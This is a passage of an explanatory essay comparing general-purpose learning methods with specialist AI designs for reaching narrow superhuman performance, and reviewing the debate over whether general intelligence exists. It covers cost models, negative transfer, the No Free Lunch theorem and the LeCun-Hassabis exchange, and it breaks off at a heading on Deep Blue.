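# General learning methods, narrow superhuman performance, and the dispute over general intelligence

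## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have two broad ways to make a machine good at something. They can study the field, such as chess or protein chemistry, and build what they know into the program. Or they can take a learning procedure that works in many fields and train it on data or practice from this one, so that it finds its own solutions. Most systems mix the two, and researchers have argued for decades about the right mixture.

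Some researchers claim that the most straightforward way to build a machine that beats every human in one important field is to use a general method rather than one designed for that field. Beating every human means getting better results than the best human experts under stated conditions of time, tools and scoring. The claim matters most for fields in which such a machine would have large consequences whatever else it could do. Mathematics and cybersecurity are the usual candidates.

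Others expect specialist design to work better. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a system with limited resources achieves more when it uses them on fewer tasks. They add that human intelligence is specialised too. Yann LeCun, a co-author, has clashed publicly with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, over this point.

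The claim is too vague to test as it stands. "General" and "most straightforward" can each mean several things, and a case that supports one reading is often irrelevant to another.

### What "general" can describe

The word "general" can describe the learning algorithm. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, contrasts AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, with Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue played no board game except chess, whereas a variant of AlphaGo's algorithm went on to break records in chess and excel at Atari video games. That algorithm was general even though the individual networks it produced were not, since a network trained only on Go can play only Go.

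A frontier language model is general in another way: one trained system does many jobs. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives the examples of writing holiday itineraries and checking code for errors.

The word "general" can also refer to an underlying ability to learn. The essay *General intelligence* describes a machine that could learn a very wide variety of domains, including some it had no information about when it was first switched on. Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, similarly distinguishes agents optimised for each task from agents that learn new tasks with little or no specific training, by generalising from earlier experience. By this standard, a system could contain a great deal of knowledge and still not be very general.

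These are easy to confuse. AlphaGo's history is good evidence about algorithms but weak evidence about language models. A language model's breadth may or may not reflect one underlying ability. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two hypotheses about competence across fields, either of which would look broad from the outside: that it comes from a single compact, widely applicable algorithm, or that it comes from many narrow optimisers glued together.

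### How a model acquires its abilities

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge and varied body of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples from the field or type of task they care about.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores instead of from examples to imitate. The system makes an attempt, software or a person scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Compute used at answering time is the processing a trained model does on a question before it replies, such as writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or making several attempts and keeping the most common answer.

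The Chinese company DeepSeek clearly demonstrated the last two. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, took a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct final answers, without constraining its reasoning. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions grew longer. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. The method needs hard questions, plenty of compute and a reliable way to check answers, which is available in mathematics and programming but not in many other fields. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* states that every major general-purpose model now goes through this kind of reinforcement learning, and that the advance has been greatest where answers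 are easy to verify.

But the model DeepSeek trained this way was weak at writing and at open-ended factual questions, and the company needed further, broader training to fix this. So a general model can become somewhat more specialised without anyone changing its design.

### Five routes to a narrow superhuman system

With those terms in hand, there are five ways to go about building a machine that is superhuman in one field.

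1. Hand-built rules. Programmers write down what experts know and the program applies it.
2. A general-purpose learning algorithm trained on one domain. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the standard example.
3. A general-purpose model used as it is. The user puts the problem in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and changes nothing inside the model. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) uses the name in-context learning for this.
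4. The same model, fine-tuned on the domain or put in a scaffold, meaning software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a way to select among its answers.
5. A general-purpose model that writes a specialist program. The program then does the work, and the model need not be running at all.

The categories of general and narrow systems overlap. *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model based Systems* (2023) treats adapting a general model or training one from scratch for a single task as a major design decision, but it also describes general models that pass parts of a task to small specialist models.

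Both sides can cite the success of a general-purpose algorithm trained on a single domain. People who favour general methods count AlphaZero as support because the same learning procedure mastered several games, but people who favour specialists can count it too, because each trained network devoted all its capacity to one game. This kind of success is evidence against hand-built rules, but it leaves open whether a general-purpose *model* would have done as well.

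### Sutton's and Clune's arguments

The best-known case for general methods, Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, leaves that ambiguity almost entirely unresolved. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin. He argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, yet researchers work as if the amount available to them will stay fixed. Under that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge, which helps for a while. But when much more computation becomes available, the added knowledge has made the program too complicated to use it well, and a simpler program built on search or learning overtakes it.

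Sutton gives four examples. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also used self-play, learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

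Each of these is a single domain, and the 1997 chess machine even used special hardware. Sutton argues against hand-coding knowledge, not against training a system on only one field, so the essay alone doesn't show that a general-purpose language model will beat a dedicated system. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson and still favor specialized systems. They write that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still gain from concentrating on proteins. They worry about negative transfer, where training on one task makes a system worse at another because the two compete for the same network. They grant that tasks with shared structure can help each other instead. Researchers would have to measure which effect dominates in a given field.

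The essay is also an interpretation of history, not a proof. Sutton picked the four cases, and in one of them, computer vision, some built-in structure survived. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution (the same small filter applied all over an image) and certain invariances.

A second early statement appears in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), which describes a repeating sequence. Researchers first program a solution by hand, then hand-design some components and let learning combine them, and finally, with enough data and computation, learn the whole system. Vision reached the last stage around 2012. Clune observes that the fully learned system often performs better and also transfers more easily to new problems. His statement is closer to the claim than Sutton's essay in one respect, because it links better performance to wider applicability and Sutton's essay does not.

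Clune then extends the trend to the machinery of learning. He proposes AI-generating algorithms, which would learn their own network architectures and learning rules and generate their own training environments. He cites Darwinian evolution as an existence proof, since it is a simple algorithm that produced the human mind, though with an unfathomable amount of computation. He thinks this path is somewhat more likely than assembling AI by hand to reach general AI first, though he calls the two roughly equally promising. His goal is general AI, and he doesn't ask whether the same path is the quickest way to a machine that excels in one field. In a footnote, he sets aside the dispute over whether general intelligence exists.

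### What "most straightforward" can mean

A route may be the most straightforward because its builders need to know the least about the field, because it costs the least, or because it gets there first. Sutton's argument is mainly about how much the builders need to know. It doesn't settle which route gets there first, since he holds that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and that early help could carry a specialist program past the best humans before a general method overtakes it. In Go, decades of encoded knowledge never produced a champion. The order of arrival matters most for forecasting, which was at stake in a long debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A company deciding what to build will care more about cost.

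Cost is the easiest of the three to write down. Let G be the fixed cost of a general model, a the cost of adapting it to one domain, and c the cost of building a specialist for one domain from scratch. Over N domains the general route costs G + Na and the specialist route costs Nc, so the general route is cheaper when

G < N(c − a).

Suppose, for illustration, that G is $10 billion, a is $10 million and c is $200 million. The general method then saves $190 million per domain. Over 52 domains it saves $9.88 billion, slightly less than G, so it becomes the cheaper option at the 53rd. Someone who wants a superhuman machine in only one field, and must pay the full cost, would spend less by building the specialist.

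Economists call savings of this type economies of scope, and *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* expects them to be very large for general models, because one model serves so many industries with minor changes. These savings can be measured on a small scale. In *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*, Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024) divided the training time of small language models at Apple in this way. One design needed up to 650 hours of graphics-processor time for shared training and at most half an hour more per domain. Pretraining a separate small model for each domain needed no shared training but took up to 130 hours per domain. At these maximums, the shared design takes less total time once there are six or more domains. However, the separately pretrained models predicted text in their own domains better. The inequality assumes that both routes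 reach the required standard, so it doesn't apply if no amount of adaptation gets the general model there.

The sum changes once somebody has already paid G for other reasons. Each new domain then costs a by the general route and c by the narrow one, or $10 million against $200 million in the invented example, so the general route is cheaper from the first domain on. The large AI companies seem to be in this position, since they build general models to sell to everybody. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which some 10% went on the final training of released models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds in 2026. No single narrow field needs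 to justify such sums. Adaptation can be very cheap by comparison. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the training that turned DeepSeek's base model into its reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base.

Running costs favor specialists, because a general model is usually larger and so costs more each time someone uses it. If serving it costs an extra s per domain over its lifetime, the condition becomes G < N(c − a − s). In the invented example, an s of $50 million raises the break-even point from 53 domains to 72, and at $190 million the general model never breaks even.

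*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) set up a calculation of this sort for medical text, weighing the one-time compute needed to pretrain a small clinical model against the extra compute needed to run a large general one. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (DatologyAI team, 2026) compared a model of 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on domain data throughout pretraining, with one of 3 billion that was trained on the data only in fine-tuning. The smaller model took more compute to train but less to run, and its total compute fell below the larger model's after about 1 trillion tokens, or word pieces, of use. That is a lot of use for a niche application, though not for a popular one.

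### What a fair comparison needs

Many published studies compare general and specialist systems, but most can't settle the question because the systems differ in more than specialisation. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 24 general-purpose models and four science-specialised ones on questions about real experiments. The general models averaged 37.3% and the specialised ones 25.0%, but the paper cautions that the comparison does not separate specialisation from model size, training or settings at answering time. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) has the same difficulty. Its astronomy models were not adapted from the strongest general models, so weak results might be due to the base models rather than the specialisation in astronomy.

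Testing the claim therefore requires knowing the compute behind each system. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) trained a very large general science model on the same core biological data as an existing specialist biology model, but with more fluent wording. On one protein task, the general model scored 78.14 and the specialist scored 2.57. Because the data were nearly the same, most of the gap must have another source. But the general model was larger as well as broader, so the result can't show how much each difference contributed.

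Testing the claim also requires knowing the training data. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a small model trained only on 60,000 synthetic examples from one narrow area of mechanical engineering. The paper acknowledges that it lacks the most informative comparison, a general model of similar size fine-tuned on the same examples. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether training on nothing else helped or whether the examples alone explain the model's performance.

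Both systems should also take the same test on the same date. The date matters because general models improve in a field even when nobody is targeting it. *ELBench* (2026), a set of tests for educational use, found that within months of the release of two strong education-specialised models, general models had matched or passed their education scores through ordinary version updates. A specialist can therefore lose its lead without any change in the merits of specialisation. The choice of test matters too. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared models on retinal images and found that those pretrained on everyday photographs equalled or beat a specialist ten times their size on three of four tasks. The specialist won only on the hardest task, grading the severity of diabetic eye disease. A comparison using just one of the four tasks could therefore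 have supported either conclusion, depending on the task chosen.

The DatologyAI experiments come closest to meeting all these conditions. They held the architecture and the amount of pretraining fixed, used the same 300 million tokens of domain data in each arm, and varied only whether those data were introduced during pretraining or held back until fine-tuning. Introducing them during pretraining produced better results in chemistry, music and mathematical proof. But the models that did better still took at least 95% of their pretraining text from general web data, so the experiments support adding specialist data early and give little support to leaving general data out.

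Control of that kind is possible with small research models but mostly not with frontier systems because, as Denain and Wu remark, companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute. Comparing frontier systems can still establish which was better on a given test at a given date, but any explanation for the difference has to stay tentative.

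## The argument over whether general intelligence exists

Goldfeder and colleagues recommend specialist systems, and they also deny that anyone, including humans, has general intelligence. If they are right, a company that hopes to get a superhuman mathematician by first building a general intelligence is aiming at something that doesn't exist.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which LeCun explained why his group at Meta avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine with the breadth of a human mind. He said human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". He was blunter later, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he told a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's impression of their own generality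 is an illusion. His example was chess, which he thinks people play terribly because they lack the speed and memory to explore a large tree of possible moves.

Hassabis answered on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that the brain and large AI models both approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

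LeCun's side replies with an argument about efficiency. Goldfeder and colleagues write that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that turns 40 yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer must give an answer for each of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) combinations of inputs, so there are about 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion such rules. A machine with a gigabyte of memory, or 8 billion bits, has at most 2 to the power of 8 billion states and can't represent more rules than that, so it misses nearly all of them. But the same argument applies to every finite machine, and almost all the missing rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want.

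Hassabis's argument has a gap too, because even an old home computer could run any program if it had enough extra memory. Running a supplied program is much easier than working out from experience which program to run, and only the second looks like intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that a universal machine usually runs an algorithm much more slowly than the machine it imitates, which could well make it much less intelligent.

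The two men disagreed about what "general" means and whether human intelligence is general, but they shared some doubts about current AI. A month after the exchange, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that both had said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis thought existing systems were "nowhere near" it. By May, according to The Decoder, Hassabis believed AGI was possible within five years.

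### The proposal for superhuman adaptable intelligence

In a February 2026 paper, LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, and that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general. They also argue that researchers and companies don't agree on what AGI means, that the existing definitions are all inadequate, and that the field should instead aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence.

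People who call humans general may mean that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and understanding a scene. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that evolution selected for exactly these skills because survival required them, so the range looks wide only to humans. Others may mean that humans can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues answer with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, yet he is much weaker than the best programs, and it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats him with modern computers. They argue that people think he is good at chess because they compare him with other people.

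The comparison between Carlsen and a chess program shows that human skill at chess has a low ceiling. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because it measures how well Carlsen ends up playing, while the paper proposes judging intelligence by how fast a system learns. Measuring that would also require counting how many games Carlsen and the program each needed, or how much chess knowledge the programmers had built in. The paper doesn't do this.

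Its case against existing definitions uses three criteria. A definition should describe something achievable, it should be consistent, and there should be a way to measure progress towards it. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which the paper finds inconsistent because adults aren't general. OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fails on measurement because the list of tasks keeps growing. (The same wording also appears elsewhere in the paper's table under another group's name, and there the paper faults it for inconsistency.)

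The proposed replacement is a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. It is measured by how quickly it learns new skills. This is a broad target for a paper that argues against generality, and Hassabis could accept most of it and still call it general intelligence. The authors expect the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They reply that words matter when they set the goal of a whole field, because a goal modelled on people might leave out valuable things that people can't do.

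Speed of learning is also harder to measure than the paper suggests. A system that already has a skill needs no time to learn it, so a tester who ignores prior skills will mistake them for quick learning. The tester still has to choose the tasks, and the paper leaves open how to decide which ones are useful.

François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* had already defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, adjusted for what the designers built in, how much experience the system has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs start with equal knowledge and reach the same standard in an unfamiliar game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. Chollet's definition ranks the first far higher, even though a tournament would rate them equal. Goldfeder and colleagues call this the definition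 closest to their own, but they object to the word "general", which Chollet himself applies to people only "in a limited sense", and to his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence.

The paper also favours self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of unlabelled data, and world models, internal simulations that a system can use for planning. It criticises models that produce text one piece at a time, arguing that their errors compound. If each piece has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that n pieces are all correct is (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-piece answer has no errors about 37% of the time. But this formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote longer solutions as its mathematics score rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that length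 alone makes answers unreliable.

### The case that people are general

Nate Soares made the opposite case in 2015 in *Four Background Claims*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He claims that humans have a very general ability to solve problems across diverse fields. His main evidence is how readily people master subjects that were foreign to their ancestors. Natural selection can't have equipped people for calculus or aircraft design in particular, because their ancestors' survival never depended on either.

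Soares also points out that the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only about 2.8 million years ago, a short time for evolution. He concludes that whatever separates people from chimpanzees can't be extremely complicated, and that engineers may need only a fairly short list of key insights to reproduce it.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a later book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, develops the idea by comparing people with animals. A falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface, and neither could survive the other's dive. People have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Soares and Yudkowsky concede that humans are not universal and, like LeCun, give the example of chess, which nobody can play as well as the best programs within the time limits of a game. They claim only that people are more general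 than a mouse or a chess computer. They advise judging generality by how much a mind learns rather than how much it knows.

They illustrate this with two people new to a town. Alice memorises her routes to the shops and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her routes, but Beth can get to places she has never been, avoid traffic, or even design streets for another town. Comparing them only on Alice's routes would show none of Beth's advantage. They admit that they have no formal theory of Beth's ability.

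The argument from foreign domains is good evidence that human learning reaches well beyond what evolution directly rewarded, and the Carlsen argument doesn't weaken it. The argument from time is weaker. Modern humans spent many thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built civilisations, so much of what separates an engineer from a chimpanzee came later, from language, writing, mathematics and other inherited tools. A short genetic recipe may be necessary but far from sufficient. Training an AI on human text can also give it much of that inheritance.

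### Minds made of modules

Soares says he is arguing mainly against the view that people have a collection of special-purpose modules and no general ability. He attributes versions of this view to Robin Hanson, the economist in the forecasting debate with Yudkowsky.

In cognitive science, the modern form of the idea comes from Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor was describing systems such as vision and speech recognition, which work quickly, automatically and without using what the person knows. For example, two lines of equal length with arrowheads pointing different ways still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. But Fodor made an exception for reasoning and forming beliefs, which can draw on anything a person knows.

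The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby applied the idea of modules to reasoning as well. In experiments that Cosmides published in 1989, people had to decide which cards to turn over to check whether an if-then rule had been broken. Most people fail this puzzle when the cards show letters and numbers. They do much better when the rule is a social bargain and breaking it means taking a benefit without giving what is owed in return. Cosmides inferred that the mind has a dedicated mechanism for detecting cheats. Other psychologists think people do better because the social wording makes the relevant cards easier to spot.

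Brain injuries provide firmer evidence for the modular view. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Evidently, language is largely separate from those skills. However, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which would be unexpected if the mind consisted of fully independent modules.

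These findings about how the mind is built don't refute Soares's claim about what it can learn. He accepts that general intelligence presumably consists of several interacting faculties. A person could have separate faculties for language, space and dealing with other people, and still learn quantum mechanics by using them together. To refute him, the modular side would have to show that people fail in fields where no old module can be put to new use. Chess at the level of the best programs may be such a field, but most of science and engineering doesn't seem to be.

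### Universal intelligence

Universal intelligence, which Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with the general kind, has an exact definition. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave it in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a stock market. E is the set of all computable environments, with rewards scaled so that each environment's total is at most 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

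Legg and Hutter's measure rewards breadth, but the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. On those two environments alone, an agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores about nine times as much as an agent that does the reverse.

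Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as unachievable, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. That rules out a perfect score, but the formula defines a scale, and an agent can be higher or lower on it without being near the top. A more damaging objection is that nobody can compute K in general, so nobody can compute a score. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a usable test would need further work. Their measure also leaves out how much computation the agent uses, which LeCun wants to count.

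### The No Free Lunch theorem

The mathematical argument for specialisation rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in its best-known form in 1997. Every learning method does equally well when its performance is averaged over all possible problems, so a method that beats its rivals on some problems must do worse than them on others.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to label them. A learner sees the first two labels and must predict the third. Learner A always predicts that the third label will match the second, and learner B always predicts the opposite.

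| First label | Second label | Third label | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and no rule can do better. For any first two labels, exactly two labelings fit, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

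The result depends on giving all eight labelings equal weight. If the two uniform ones, 000 and 111, instead each occur a quarter of the time, and the other six a twelfth of the time each, learner A is right two thirds of the time and learner B one third. A's advantage comes from a general assumption that neighbouring inputs tend to have the same label, which is usually true with these frequencies, and not from special knowledge of any particular problem.

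Goldblum and his co-authors make this reply for neural networks in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit that structure well. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a string's shortest description, helps to show how unusual such structure is. Among strings of bits of a given length, fewer than one in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short descriptions. Data drawn evenly from all possibilities would therefore look like noise, with nothing in it to learn, whereas photographs, sentences and protein sequences have structure that can be learned.

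So the theorem rules out a method that is best at everything conceivable, and it rules out learning without assumptions. It leaves open whether one set of assumptions could work well in mathematics, biology and programming alike, which depends on what the world is like. The theorem is also no argument for specialised systems as such, because if all functions were equally likely, a system devoted to one field would also guess unseen cases no better than chance.

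Goldfeder and colleagues restate Wolpert and Macready's theorem as an argument about energy. They say that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each falls to zero, so a system that learns fewer tasks will do better at them. This is a different argument, which the theorem's proof doesn't support. The energy argument assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, but a student who learns algebra for physics doesn't have to learn it again for economics.

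### Negative transfer

Researchers can measure how much of the effort spent learning one task carries over to another. When learning one task makes performance on another worse, this is called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues say negative transfer can happen because tasks compete for room in the network, or because they pull its parameters in opposite directions during training. They compare this with a generalist organism, which has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them.

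The simplest possible model has a single parameter. Suppose its best value is a for one task and b for another, and a learner estimates each from noisy data with an average squared error of v. Keeping the tasks apart leaves an error of v on each. If the learner uses the average of the two estimates for both tasks, half of the noise cancels, but the compromise is off target by half the distance between a and b. The error on each task becomes

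v/2 + (a − b)²/4,

which is less than v when (a − b)² < 2v.

Sharing therefore helps when the tasks are similar or the data are scarce. With v = 1, it helps if a and b differ by less than about 1.4. With a hundred times as much data, v falls to 0.01, and a and b must differ by less than about 0.14. A specialist's advantage should be greatest in a field that has plentiful data and little in common with other fields. Where data are scarce, a system also trained on other fields may do better.

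A real network has billions of parameters, so it can share what two tasks have in common and keep the rest separate. Many large models now route each input to a subset of their parameters, and Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that specialisation wins. They have a point about the model's internal structure. But a customer still buys one model, its parts share much of their training, and its developer has built one general system rather than a separate one for each field.

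Their main example of a specialist's advantage is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They think it unlikely that one system would fold both proteins and laundry as well as two dedicated ones. They may be right, but they chose those tasks to have almost nothing in common. Mathematics and programming are much closer, and it isn't obvious in advance whether training one system on both would help or hurt. Negative transfer shows that more breadth doesn't always help, but it doesn't establish that breadth usually hurts, and a larger network can suffer less from it.

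### Whether generality has a threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that a system that has it works in a qualitatively different way. This contradicts the view used so far, that systems can be more or less general.

Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property of being able to run any computation. A set of instructions either has this property or doesn't, and one that falls just short is much less capable. Ruthenis thinks human thought has a similar property, because people can form a model of any mathematical object, using pen and paper if they run out of memory. They can also move between levels of description whose rules have little in common, such as from particles to a ball, or from grammar to a plot. He argues that any agent in a world too large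 to fit inside its head needs this ability, because it can't know in advance what the next level will be like.

Ruthenis thought the language models of 2023 lacked general intelligence. If a user tells a model that a nonsense word stands for −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, it answers 2. Ruthenis explains this as the model filling a blank in a procedure it already has. He thinks a model contains a vast tree of such procedures, but that only training can add a new one. He acknowledges that this is hard to test from outside the model, because the tree covers almost every idea in human writing.

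He expects that no system without general intelligence will contribute much to research. If he is right, a machine would need general intelligence before it could outdo every mathematician at original work, though a narrow system could still master a bounded game such as Go.

The essay *general intelligence is not that definite* rejects the threshold. Its author prefers a loose scale of capability and sees no principled place to draw a line on it. People think with words, theorems and methods that earlier people invented, and they keep inventing more. The ability to invent new ways of thinking doesn't provide a dividing line, because it also grows and isn't a separate faculty. A mathematician who devises a new concept thinks in much the same way as one who repairs a failed proof. The author admits in a footnote that there seems to be a unity to being good at things, which this view has trouble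 explaining.

Ruthenis's analogy with Turing-completeness shows that some important properties are binary, but general intelligence may not be one of them. He accepts that a system could cross the threshold and remain weak for a while, with most of its behaviour still coming from narrow procedures. This makes his view difficult to refute, because progress could look slow and uneven even if a system had crossed the threshold without anyone noticing. A sudden improvement across many unrelated fields, with no matching change in training, would be evidence for his view.

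### The claim that AI already has it

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, set LeCun's question aside and argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that some machines already have general intelligence. They use the common idea of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daily Nous reports that they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think some cases are clear, such as that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. They argue that because people judge one another by behaviour and conversation, the same evidence should count for machines, and that current models provide more of it than anyone demands of an individual person.

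They call the view that even people lack general intelligence coherent and interesting, but too disconnected from most discussion of AI to pursue. Their conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that people have general intelligence, which LeCun rejects. A reader who agrees with LeCun could still accept their evidence that the models match people on many tasks, but would conclude that the models are specialised in roughly the way people are.

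Philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous report criticised the inference from behaviour to intelligence. Tim Maudlin used an old counterexample, a huge table that lists a suitable reply to every possible input. The table would pass any typed test without being intelligent, so in his view it matters how a system produces its answers. Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for physical skills as a bias in favour of humans. Maudlin's objection is sound as a point about the concept of intelligence, but it bears little on forecasts. If a machine found flaws in software faster than any expert, its effect on cybersecurity would be the same whether or not philosophers called it intelligent.

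Another objection is that language models need vastly more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi, in the same discussion, thinks the gap is too large to dismiss in this way and shows that children learn by a different process. How much the objection matters depends on the definition of intelligence. The *Nature* definition is based on what a system can do, so a model trained on most of the internet can be generally intelligent. Chollet and LeCun ask what a system needs in order to learn, so for them the amount of training counts against the model.

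AI researchers disagree along similar lines. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general although they weren't very good. He treats generality and ability as separate dimensions, so a calculator is superhuman and narrow, while an early chatbot was broad and weak. Joscha Bach replies that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Musser wrote in September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released its model Astra and suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term AGI, found that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself.

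### What experiments could settle

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and LeCun's paper credits people with an incredible ability to adapt within the range of tasks they evolved for. Soares and Yudkowsky agree that people aren't universal. Experiments can't settle whether to call this ability general, but they can provide evidence about how far it extends, which is also in dispute.

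A researcher could measure breadth of learning by recording how many examples, or how much computation, a system needs to reach a fixed standard in each of several fields that are new to it. If the fields aren't new, the test will measure memory. New fields for people are ones their ancestors never faced, while for a language model they are problems whose methods are absent from its training data, which few outsiders can check. If the examples or computation needed rose steeply as the fields became less familiar, that would support LeCun's picture of a specialised adapter.

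Measuring transfer requires comparing two versions of a system that differ in only one respect. For example, both could get the same training in finding software flaws, and one could also get training in mathematics. If the version trained in mathematics finds more flaws, the mathematics helped, and if it finds fewer, there was negative transfer. The effect may depend on the size of the network and the amount of security data, as the one-parameter model suggests, so a single result from a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

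In that experiment the second system receives more training, so the result doesn't show whether the extra computation was well used. To measure how much performance is lost to breadth, a researcher would train both systems with the same total computation, using all of it on the target field for one and dividing it among several fields for the other. The broader system could then do worse even if transfer were positive, because training on mathematics might help with security, but less than the same amount of training on security itself. For a company that has already paid for a general model, though, the useful question is how much more it must spend for that model to match the specialist.

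## Board games from Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Experts designed some champion chess programs feature by feature, while others learned the game from only its rules. Both kinds still compete in championships every year, so chess allows a more direct comparison of the two approaches than most fields do.

### Deep Blue

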